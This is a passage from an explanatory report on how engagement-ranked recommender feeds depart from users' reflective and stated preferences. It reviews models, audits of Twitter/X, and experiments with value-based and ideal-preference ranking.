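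The charity could also ask Ruth how long she meant to stay. At p = 0.8 she wants four items and sees eight, and the four unwanted items are a measure of how moreish the feed is. This measure is useful for diagnosing the feed, but minimizing it would be a poor goal, because someone who never visits also sees no unwanted items. The charity could survey users after each session too. If satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

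The platform can also insert breaks. In the model, a break is an item with little value and little pull that leaves system 2's appetite unsatisfied. If one slot in ten on the p = 0.8 feed becomes a break with no value or pull, Ruth's session falls from eight items to about seven, and her utility rises from zero to about 1. A break would have much less effect on a feed of salad, so if many users leave when one appears, that suggests the platform's content is less like salad.

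These checks need little data, since a small survey can show whether the large engagement dataset is reliable. The duty of care would probably require an operator to run them.

### Do people come back for what they value?

In the model, system 1 controls how long Ruth stays and system 2 controls whether she comes, so return visits should be a better sign of reflective value than time spent. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta turned this idea into a statistical method in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They assume that what a user sees today affects when she returns through two channels. An urge for more brings her back soon and fades quickly, while real usefulness has a longer-lasting effect. With enough data on the timing of visits, their method can separate the two effects and rank content by the slower one. They tested it on synthetic data that they generated with both channels built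 in.

Pinterest, where people save images and links for later, has tried a related signal on its live service. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that favours items users are likely to save and revisit. Going back to a saved recipe is arguably better evidence than the original click that someone wanted it.

Most revisits on Pinterest happen within three days of saving. People tend to return to home decor, health and event planning after three to six days, and to finance and electronics sooner. A rule that counted only late returns as evidence of reflective preferences would undervalue financial advice, which people may save, use and then no longer need.

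The bigger weakness is that people don't always use system 2 to decide whether to open the app. They also open apps out of habit or because a notification arrived. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded on another site reaches users before they have had a chance to use system 2 to decide against it. People also return to a platform they dislike because their friends are there.

A drop in visits is ambiguous too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that people visit more often when the content is good, but that heavy use depletes their interest. Under those assumptions, Ruth may visit less often because last week's feed was bad, or because it was so good that she overdid it. And a user who has learned to fix her tap has no reason to return. YouTube judged its 2012 change by whether viewers came back, which is a better measure than clicks but still favours content that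 leaves something unfinished.

### Recommending to someone who may not listen

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which item a user picks, where the earlier model looked at how long she stays. Each item has an enrichment, meaning its inherent value to this user, and a temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. She picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

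choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that temptation does most of the work. Her options always include something off the platform. The recommender's aim is to maximise the enrichment of whatever she ends up doing, even if she does it elsewhere.

That often makes recommending the worthiest item a bad strategy. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix in its DVD days, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

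Two of their examples are a user who might otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising for an exam. The numbers here, including λ = 0.25, are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Off the platform: gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: revision | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

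If the user's alternative is gambling, the recommender should offer the science video, which is tempting enough for her to choose and gives her 6. She would ignore the lecture and gamble. If her alternative is revision, she would still choose the science video, but it would leave her 3 worse off. The recommender should then offer the lecture, which she will ignore in favour of her revision, or offer nothing. Adding the cat video to either list does harm, because she would choose it over everything else.

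Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is "locally greedy", meaning that in each round the platform recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user turns it down and for what she would do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment.

A real platform has to estimate these quantities. In this model, the platform observes what it showed, what the user chose and how she rated it afterwards. It can tell when she went elsewhere but not where she went, so it also surveys users about how enriching their other activities are. The estimates depend on the assumption that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The user only has to rate things and answer a few questions about her other activities.

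The strategy beat four simpler ones in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, including when the platform had to estimate the inputs it needed. It also performed best in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. These results show that the method works if people behave as modeled, but they aren't evidence that people do. The researchers expect the model to suit YouTube or Netflix better than Instagram or X, where showing someone a post nearly guarantees that she consumes it.

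Enrichment can stand for whatever users genuinely want to optimise, such as their stated preferences or their long-term benefit. This broad definition hides the conflict in Ruth's table, where the pensions explainer did better on her answers and her friend's news did better on her mood. Someone has to decide whether her answers or her mood count as enrichment before the algorithm can maximise it.

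### Training the algorithm by refusing

Many people avoid clicking on something because they don't want to be shown more of it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much of this a user would have to do to align an algorithm with her interests. The paper models the interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which one side (here, the users) commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The algorithm has access to the users' strategies and uses them to estimate which kind of user it is dealing with.

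Suppose Ruth wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for twice as long. System 2 determines whether she engages with a recommendation, and system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement, and in the analysis it learns about Ruth only from whether she engages. If she always accepts the singer's songs, continuing to offer them serves its goal. Many other listeners do want those songs, so Ruth has to show that she doesn't, and she can do so only by turning down songs she would have enjoyed.

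Let calm music be worth 10 to her and the singer 8. Refusing the singer gives up 8 now in order to gain 2 on each later occasion, so it takes four later occasions to break even. When users like Ruth are too rare to change what the algorithm offers by default, Shirali finds that refusing pays only if she looks ahead further than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

interactions, where r(b) is the reward from the content she wants and r(a) the reward from the tempting content. For Ruth this is 10/2, or five. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, it would be twenty. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the tempting content every time, and so ends up serving the algorithm's goal although the game let her move first.

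The burden is greatest when the tempting content is almost as good as what the user wants. She loses the least each time in these cases, but the small losses add up over a day of scrolling.

A "not interested" button makes this easier, even though clicking it is a nuisance. If a click lowers Ruth's utility by 1, the horizon she needs falls from five interactions to 3.5. The button lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without turning down every song. Platforms already have such buttons, and the model gives them a reason to take the clicks into account.

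Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, but real users often don't. The model still helps correct the idea that people deserve the feed they get because they trained it. Fiduciary law makes the adviser responsible for learning the client's goals. No regulator would accept an investment adviser's argument that a client should have revealed his goals by rejecting several decent investments in a row.

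### Do rushed choices make a more biased algorithm?

These models all assume that quick behaviour is a worse guide to what people want. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption in *Automating Automaticity* by studying prejudice. They hypothesised that people favour their own group more when they act automatically, and that an algorithm trained on automatic behaviour will therefore be more biased.

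In the first experiment, 981 people chose four films to watch from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and a gender. Some participants were rushed. They were told they had only five minutes and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and a slow clock. Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender belonged to their own group. For rushed participants the gap was 3.1 points, compared with a rate of roughly 18% for films recommended by someone outside their group.

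The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and tested both on the same held-out users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions above the others, compared with about one position for the algorithm trained on unrushed choices.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' own choices showed no clear bias, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller in the rushed condition (0.5 points) than in the unrushed one (0.8). Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices still favoured the men's own group more, by 3.3 positions compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can expose or enlarge a bias too faint to detect in the raw data. That explains why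 both algorithms showed bias, but not why the one trained on rushed choices showed more when the rushed choices themselves didn't.

The evidence that rushing causes the difference is therefore thin. A trial registration with the same main title, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes two planned experiments with 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute rush and the other with a one-minute rush. Each could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points between rushed and unrushed bias. The difference in the earlier experiment was only 1.7 points, in a smaller sample. The registration contains no results.

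The 2023 study also compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from fast reactions to posts, while People You May Know learns from decisions about whom to add as a friend, which users say they consider more carefully. Among 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts from friends of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher than other posts the user said she wanted to see just as much. In India, where the researchers defined groups by religion, the gap was 1.1 places. They detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

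This fits the hypothesis, but the algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the behaviour they learn from, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The yardsticks differed as well, since users rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. (Audits that compare whole feeds with what users say they want come in the next section.)

Agan and colleagues propose two corrections. A platform could survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want to, then adjust the ranking for everyone. Or it could compare a more automatic behaviour with a more deliberate one and treat systematic differences between them as a sign of bias. The first correction depends on accurate survey answers. The second assumes that deliberate behaviour is closer to what users prefer. The Twitter study found that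 reposts were stronger evidence of value than replies, which suggests that this assumption can be wrong.

### Is system 2 always right?

Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and acknowledge that one could instead describe her as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Agan and colleagues call system 2 decisions "preferences" for convenience and concede that nobody can know for certain what someone truly prefers.

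One reason to distrust system 1 is the belief that fast reactions are crude. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that they are also easier to predict than reflective judgments, so algorithms trained to predict behaviour come to specialise in them. But experiments by Melnikoff (2025) suggest that automatic evaluations can draw on a mental model of what leads to what, which psychologists had mostly thought only deliberate thinking could do. Ruth's instant interest in a headline may reflect considerable knowledge of what she will find if she clicks. This matters less for the 2022 model, which assumes only that an impulse can keep her scrolling after she would rather stop.

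Prejudice is also an unusually favourable case for system 2. Most people would want an algorithm to ignore a bias they reject on reflection, partly because the bias is unfair to others. Nobody else suffers when Ruth watches cat videos, so the fairness argument doesn't apply to her. System 2 also may not be stable. Lerman points out that people's values change over time and that feeds may help to change them, so a recommender that serves Ruth's reflective wishes may be serving wishes it helped to create.

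In the numerical example, this choice changes the value of Ruth's visit. At p = 0.8, she sees four items after system 2 would have stopped. The model counts each as a loss of 1, which makes the whole visit worth 0. Suppose she enjoys each of these items at the time, by an amount worth 0.5. If that enjoyment counts, the visit is worth 2. If it counts and is worth more than 1 per item, every extra item makes her better off, and the chips feed is good for her.

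The charity would see the same behaviour in every case, because system 2 gives no weight to the enjoyment. Ruth would still look at eight items at p = 0.8 and still quit at 0.81. Return visits can't show whether system 2's verdict on her visits should be final, because they only record that verdict. When users install their own break reminders, system 2 presumably makes that choice too, so their apparent agreement with it isn't independent evidence. Whether a reflective preference deserves this authority is a philosophical question, which a later section discusses.

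## How far do engagement-ranked feeds depart from what users say they want?

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that a feed can hold Ruth's attention while giving her less of what she wants on reflection, but it doesn't show how large that gap is on a real platform. To measure the gap, researchers need a user's actual feed, her opinion of the posts in it, and another feed for comparison. Much of the evidence comes from Twitter, now X, where a browser extension can copy a user's feed without the company's help.

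### Did users want the tweets that the algorithm picked?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter with 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown her. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts she followed. She then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether she wanted to be shown tweets like it when she used Twitter.

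Recent tweets from the accounts a user follows are a useful baseline because some users choose to follow angry people. If the algorithm's ten tweets are angrier than these, the user's choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the anger.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, so they probably rated its nonpolitical tweets higher. Both differences are small, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The extra time was therefore poor evidence that they approved of what they saw.

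The political tweets in the two feeds also differed in content.

| Share of political tweets that… | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| express anger | 52% | 62% |
| express hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| come from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| come from the other side | 11% | 16% |

More than half of the political tweets from followed accounts were angry, so most of the anger came from people users had chosen to follow. The algorithm raised the share of angry political tweets by ten percentage points. It also showed users more tweets from the other political side, whereas critics usually worry that algorithms surround people with those who agree with them. But users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading the chronological ones.

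Across all tweets, the algorithm's choices made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also a little happier, by 0.12. (A reaction to one tweet is a long way from an effect on mental health, which a later section discusses.)

The participants were younger than Twitter's users overall, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They also judged every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The audit compared feeds but did not record what each user did with the tweets. Some of the unwanted political tweets the algorithm chose may be ones that users would have clicked on against their better judgment, while others may be bad predictions that users would have ignored.

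The accounts a user follows are also an imperfect record of her own choices. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. A chronological feed can therefore contain posts from accounts that the user followed because of the algorithm, which would make the algorithm's influence look smaller than it is.

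All these figures describe an old system. Twitter became X in July 2023, and the company has since changed its ranking, including the weight on replies.

### What would users' answers put in the feed?

Milli and colleagues also used the survey to build a third feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Because users' answers determined this feed, it was bound to do well on them. The researchers didn't know in advance what the feed would contain, and they treated this part of the work as exploratory.

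The feed based on users' stated preferences was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked feed, and it made readers happier. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. This suggests that users, on average, wanted less hostility towards their own side rather than less hostility overall. The new feed also did no better than the engagement-ranked one at improving how readers felt about the other side.

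The small pool of tweets may be partly responsible. Users might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but there may have been few among the twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement.

Users' answers also left room to improve the feed. Suppose Ruth says yes to seven tweets, is indifferent to eight and says no to five. A ten-tweet feed would include the seven she wants and three she doesn't mind either way. The researchers first chose among the indifferent tweets at random. When they chose the less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer showed users more tweets from their own side, and it satisfied their stated preferences just as well. An operator with a duty to Ruth could do the same without overriding anything she had said.

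These results differ from those of the Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which the engagement-trained News Feed favoured users' own race or religion more than users said they wanted. On Twitter, it was ranking by stated preference that favoured the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove that preference from their feeds.

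### Do amplified posts fit users' values?

A person's opinion of twenty tweets may depend on her mood, but her values should be more stable. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' values with what X's algorithm promotes in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

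They measured values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which researchers have validated across cultures. It sorts 19 basic values into four groups. Self-transcendence includes caring for others and protecting nature, conservation includes tradition, security and following rules, and self-enhancement includes power and achievement. The fourth group is openness to change. Most people care about nearly all of these values to some degree but rank them differently.

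Users reported their own values, and a browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to be promoted in "For You". Posts about rules, security and tradition got the largest boost, while posts about caring, dependability and nature were less likely to be promoted.

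The study compared these patterns with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the 19 values are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified.

A correlation of −0.150 is weak. Given any two of the 19 values, an algorithm that ignored Ruth's values would have a 50% chance of favouring the one she cares about more. At −0.150 the chance is roughly 45%, while for the accounts she follows it is about 60%. The algorithm is therefore only slightly worse than chance, but it starts from posts that fit her values fairly well and promotes the ones that fit less well.

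Democrats had a correlation of −0.229 and Republicans −0.041. Three of the researchers, in an article that Stuff republished, describe the content as more than four times more misaligned for Democrats. That ratio is misleading because the Republican figure is so close to zero. The party difference held up in the team's preregistered replication, where the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, but no such ratio can be calculated there because the Republican correlation was no longer negative.

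Users in both parties believed the algorithm favoured posts that fitted their values, so they may not notice the mismatch enough to complain.

Caring about something also differs from wanting to read about it. A nurse who puts caring above everything else may open X to get away from it. And since the labels record the values that a post expresses, a post attacking environmental rules would probably count against the feed of a conservationist who needs to know what her opponents are planning. These examples don't make the correlation meaningless, but they make it weaker evidence about what users want from a feed than a direct question would be. (Users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a 2025 study, chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking; the next section covers such feeds.)

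### Are replies to blame?

To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what users did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table gives the correlation between users' own values and the values in the posts they responded to.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

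People like and repost content that fits their values, while their replies are almost unrelated to those values. This agrees with the earlier Twitter research, which found that a repost was stronger evidence of value than a reply. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes too far in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most engagement consists of likes and reposts.

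Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 formula gave each reply a weight of 13.5 and each like a weight of 0.5. With 7 replies and 93 likes, the replies would contribute 94.5 and the likes 46.5, so replies would count for two-thirds of the total. If a Democrat sometimes replies to posts that offend her, a system using those weights could end up showing her more of them, giving her more to reply to.

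The article in Stuff calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but according to the paper, future work must test this mechanism causally. The engagement data cover 961 responses from 149 people. If 6.8% of those responses were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 responses, split between two parties.

The results also don't fit a simple feedback loop. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all leaned towards their own values, yet in the main study the algorithm leaned slightly against those values. The feed must have been responding to something besides each user's own behaviour, possibly other users' behaviour. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

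The algorithm may also have favoured some accounts regardless of who was reading. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed the feeds from the February 2023 audit in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2026). They found that the algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning or neutral ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. That would make the feed a worse fit for Democrats even if nobody replied in anger. Epstein told 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the party difference might reflect the supply of right-wing content or the psychology of the two parties, but didn't want to speculate further.

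Some of the best evidence for the role of replies comes from X itself. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 by saying X's algorithm no longer favours replies as it once did. According to Bier, the component that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry responses. He said that a month earlier X had multiplied that component by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check that figure, which depends on what X counts as ragebait. But if it is even roughly right, changing how the system treated replies made a large difference.

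### How do users explain the gap?

Large audits measure the mismatch but don't record what users think of it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had first taken a two-part test. In one part, they had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to react instinctively. In the other, they divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed.

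Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but in the timed feed they didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones. The researchers counted a participant as having a gap between coin allocations and engagement if the participant engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none.

The study can't show how common gaps are, because it excluded four people who showed none. Its aim was to learn how people understand the conflict. The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had a gap, but the criteria were easy to meet. A single impulsive tap was enough to qualify, and giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection when ten coins spread over eight posts average 1.25 each. The timer also applied to only one of the two tasks, which makes some difference between them likely.

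In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

Most participants blamed the platforms. They said that controversy attracts attention, which makes money, and that the most opinionated users shape everyone else's feeds. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value for an ideal feed, while only five mentioned entertainment.

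Participants' values sometimes conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Another said that someone might feel liberal on some days and not on others. Two participants wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement algorithm would. A platform that followed their choices exactly would still fail to give them what they wanted. This is a problem of information and falls under the duty of care.

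### Are the survey answers too flattering?

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. They may also say what they guess the researcher hopes to hear. For these reasons, economists often trust behaviour more than surveys. If Ruth tells a survey that she wants accurate news and then spends the evening reading gossip, her answer may reflect what she wants less accurately than her reading does.

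Survey answers may be the least reliable guide to what users want in their own feeds when the question is about what platforms ought to do. Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 people chosen to represent the US population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents believed that divisive and negative posts, moral outrage and misinformation spread widely, and thought that they shouldn't. People can easily say they disapprove of misinformation without meaning it. Even a sincere answer is about what should spread through society, and someone can think divisive posts shouldn't spread while enjoying a political quarrel in her own feed.

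Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the bias. Their coin task avoided labels such as "divisive", and in the interviews participants arranged a feed for a fictional person so that they didn't have to defend their own habits. But people often make worthier choices for others than for themselves, so what participants thought the fictional person should see may not be what they want to see themselves.

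Participants in the Twitter audit turned down insults to their own side but kept the ones aimed at their opponents. This is some evidence that they weren't mainly trying to look good, since they would then presumably have turned down both.

X's algorithm demoted posts about caring, so a user who exaggerated how much she valued caring would make the algorithm look worse. Such exaggeration could explain part of the negative correlation. But users' answers also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked, so the answers weren't just attempts to look good. Reposts matched the answers best, but reposts are public, so users may have chosen them to impress others too.

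The evidence most strongly supports the modest claim that in early 2023 Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that users wanted somewhat less than the ones they would have seen without it. Self-flattering answers from users probably don't explain all of that difference.

### When is a gap disloyal?

Suppose Ruth replies to a post she hates. She may have lost her temper, or she may think false claims deserve an answer and would defend her reply the next morning. Comparing the values the post expresses with hers can't tell these cases apart, because the post clashes with her values in both.

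The question in the Twitter audit is better, since a user who wants to argue can say that she wants to see such tweets. Users on average wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, so a considered wish to argue can't explain the overall result, although it may be true of some users. None of these studies included a later question about whether users were glad to have seen the posts they replied to. X could easily collect this data, and an operator with a duty of care would have good reason to.

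A gap between a feed and what users say they want doesn't prove bad faith, because the charity running Ruth's feed could have copied X's old weights by mistake. A chronological feed also isn't the standard of loyalty, since users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

Bier's statement is some evidence that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. A fiduciary who learned this would have to act on it even if the quarrels were good for business. Bier didn't say how long X had known before it changed the ranking. A few weeks may simply have been the time engineers needed for a fix, but if X had known for years and kept the old setting because it was profitable, that would be disloyalty even under the narrow reading of the duty.

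## What happens when recommenders follow users' stated wishes?

An operator that asks users what they want must decide how far to act on their answers. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argued that recommenders should use what users say as well as what they do. The field had started with ratings and was by then moving to clicks and purchases, which usually produce recommendations that users respond to better. Ekstrand and Willemsen accepted this but focused on the exceptions. They recalled a talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that the company's main measure, whether people watch, can't distinguish a viewer who benefits from the service from one who is addicted to it.

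When a user says one thing and does another, she may not understand what she really wants. If so, a recommender should ignore her words and follow her behaviour. But she may instead be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, and a recommender that learns from her past will then perpetuate it.

They expected behaviour to be a poor guide for someone who wants to eat better, change her taste in music or see fewer posts that she hate-reads. One of their examples is an energy-saving recommender, which orders measures from easy (turning off the lights) to hard (buying an efficient washing machine) and suggests those within a user's ability. The recommender can use her past behaviour to work out where she should start, but she has to set the goal herself.

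Ekstrand and Willemsen proposed giving users a say in designing a recommender, choosing between algorithms, supplying its data and judging its results. They ran no experiment of their own, but later researchers have tried several of these ideas.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders from the same data. They showed 52 social media posts about news articles to 898 people and asked two questions about each article: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also asked how likely participants were to read the article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They then trained models to use a person's answers to the last two questions for 42 of the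 articles to predict how much that person would actually and ideally want to read each of the other ten.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered only the now-and-later questions, and the models estimated their ideals. Each person then received one of the ten remaining articles, either the one the models predicted they would actually most want, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want, or a random one.

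The two models often recommended the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their recommendations differed. The actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips.

| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
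| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All the figures except the first and last are averages on a seven-point scale. People enjoyed the ideal-preference article less but thought it had done them more good. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

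These outcomes are all self-reports from a single session, most of them given straight after reading one article. The monthly price was hypothetical, and in a pilot study almost half said they would pay nothing. The question about feeling better off is also close to the question about ideals. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably say it did her good, whether or not she ever does anything about her pension. Asking participants again a month later would be a stronger test.

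Participants chose between the recommended article and one drawn at random from the ten, but they all had to read the recommended one. On a real platform, the 60% who passed over the ideal-preference article would have got nothing from it. Khambatta and colleagues found that the benefits were not limited to people who had chosen the article, but a recommender still has to get people to accept its suggestions, as Anwar and colleagues showed with their model.

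The choice of articles also favoured the ideal-preference model. The researchers had picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. When they simulated recommendations for their first group of participants, switching from the actual-preference article to the ideal-preference one raised the ideal rating by about 15 points out of 100 and lowered the actual rating by only about 4. If the ideal-preference articles had been duller, the actual rating would have fallen further.

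Even so, the experiment offers some evidence that people don't mention ideals only to look good. Participants who received the ideal-preference article were slightly more inclined to use the service again, although they enjoyed their reading less.

### Setting the values of a feed

Khambatta and colleagues' recommender guessed at people's ideals without giving them any way to correct the guess. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which users set the priorities themselves. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, reads each post and gives it a score from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A post's score is then

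score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each w is the user's weight and each v is the post's score for that value. The system sorts the feed from the highest score to the lowest and breaks ties by keeping the platform's original order. The formula has the same form as an ordinary value model, but the user chooses the weights and they apply to what a post expresses, where a platform's weights apply to how she is likely to react.

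Suppose Ruth gives caring a weight of 1, personal security 0.5 and power −1, and leaves the rest at 0. Her friend's news scores 4 for caring, so its total is 4. The pensions explainer scores 6 for personal security, so its total is 3. The political quarrel scores 3 for caring, because it concerns a hospital, but 5 for power, so its total is −2 and it ranks last.

The method gives a post 0 for a value whether the post contradicts that value or has nothing to do with it, so a post mocking kindness and a picture of a bridge both score 0 on caring. Because the method adds up the scores, posts that express many values tend to rise. In the experiments, re-ranking made the feeds richer in all 19 values on average. A user who asked for more caring might therefore also get a more earnest feed.

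GPT-4o labels posts about as well as people do. On 4,562 posts rated by at least four people, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters' scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

The first experiment tested whether users could see the effect. The researchers gave 141 American users of X a questionnaire about their values and collected posts from their "For You" feeds. For each of a participant's top values, they showed her two versions of her feed, one ranked by that value and the other by X, and asked which contained more of the value. Participants were right 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 90% for caring but no better than chance for respect, which the system defines as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

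In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Moving sliders beyond the second made no significant difference. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it about 45% of the time with one slider and about 23% of the time with several.

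This is a problem for any scheme that relies on users to notice when a platform disregards their settings. If an operator ignored three of Ruth's sliders, she would often not realise. Somebody with access to the ranking would have to check for her.

Recognising a feed also doesn't mean wanting it. Each participant took part in only one session, so the experiments didn't test whether people would keep choosing their value-ranked feed after a week. All the posts came from X's algorithmic feed, so a user who wanted more posts about nature could get only those that X had already selected.

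The slider settings bear on the earlier question of whether people want to read about the things they value. Among the 47 participants who could move every slider, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with participants' own values, and nearly all the individual correlations were positive. But the participants had just filled in a questionnaire about those values and had been asked to create a feed that matched them. A nurse who opens X to get away from caring might have set the sliders quite differently at the end of a shift.

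Some participants complained that they could move too few sliders, and others that 19 were too many. The researchers suggest letting people describe what they want in their own words. Ruth could then ask for caring and public safety in political posts only, a condition that the sliders can't express. Khambatta and colleagues had simpler requests in mind, such as more about saving for retirement and less celebrity gossip. Ruth could say what she means more easily in words, but checking whether the feed matched her request would probably be harder, because a sentence has no fixed weight that an auditor could look up.

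### Will users pay for a recommender that serves them?

Users could choose between several recommenders instead of adjusting one. Bluesky, a social network, already lets people subscribe to different feeds. Competition could reward the recommenders that serve their users' interests, provided users can tell which ones do.

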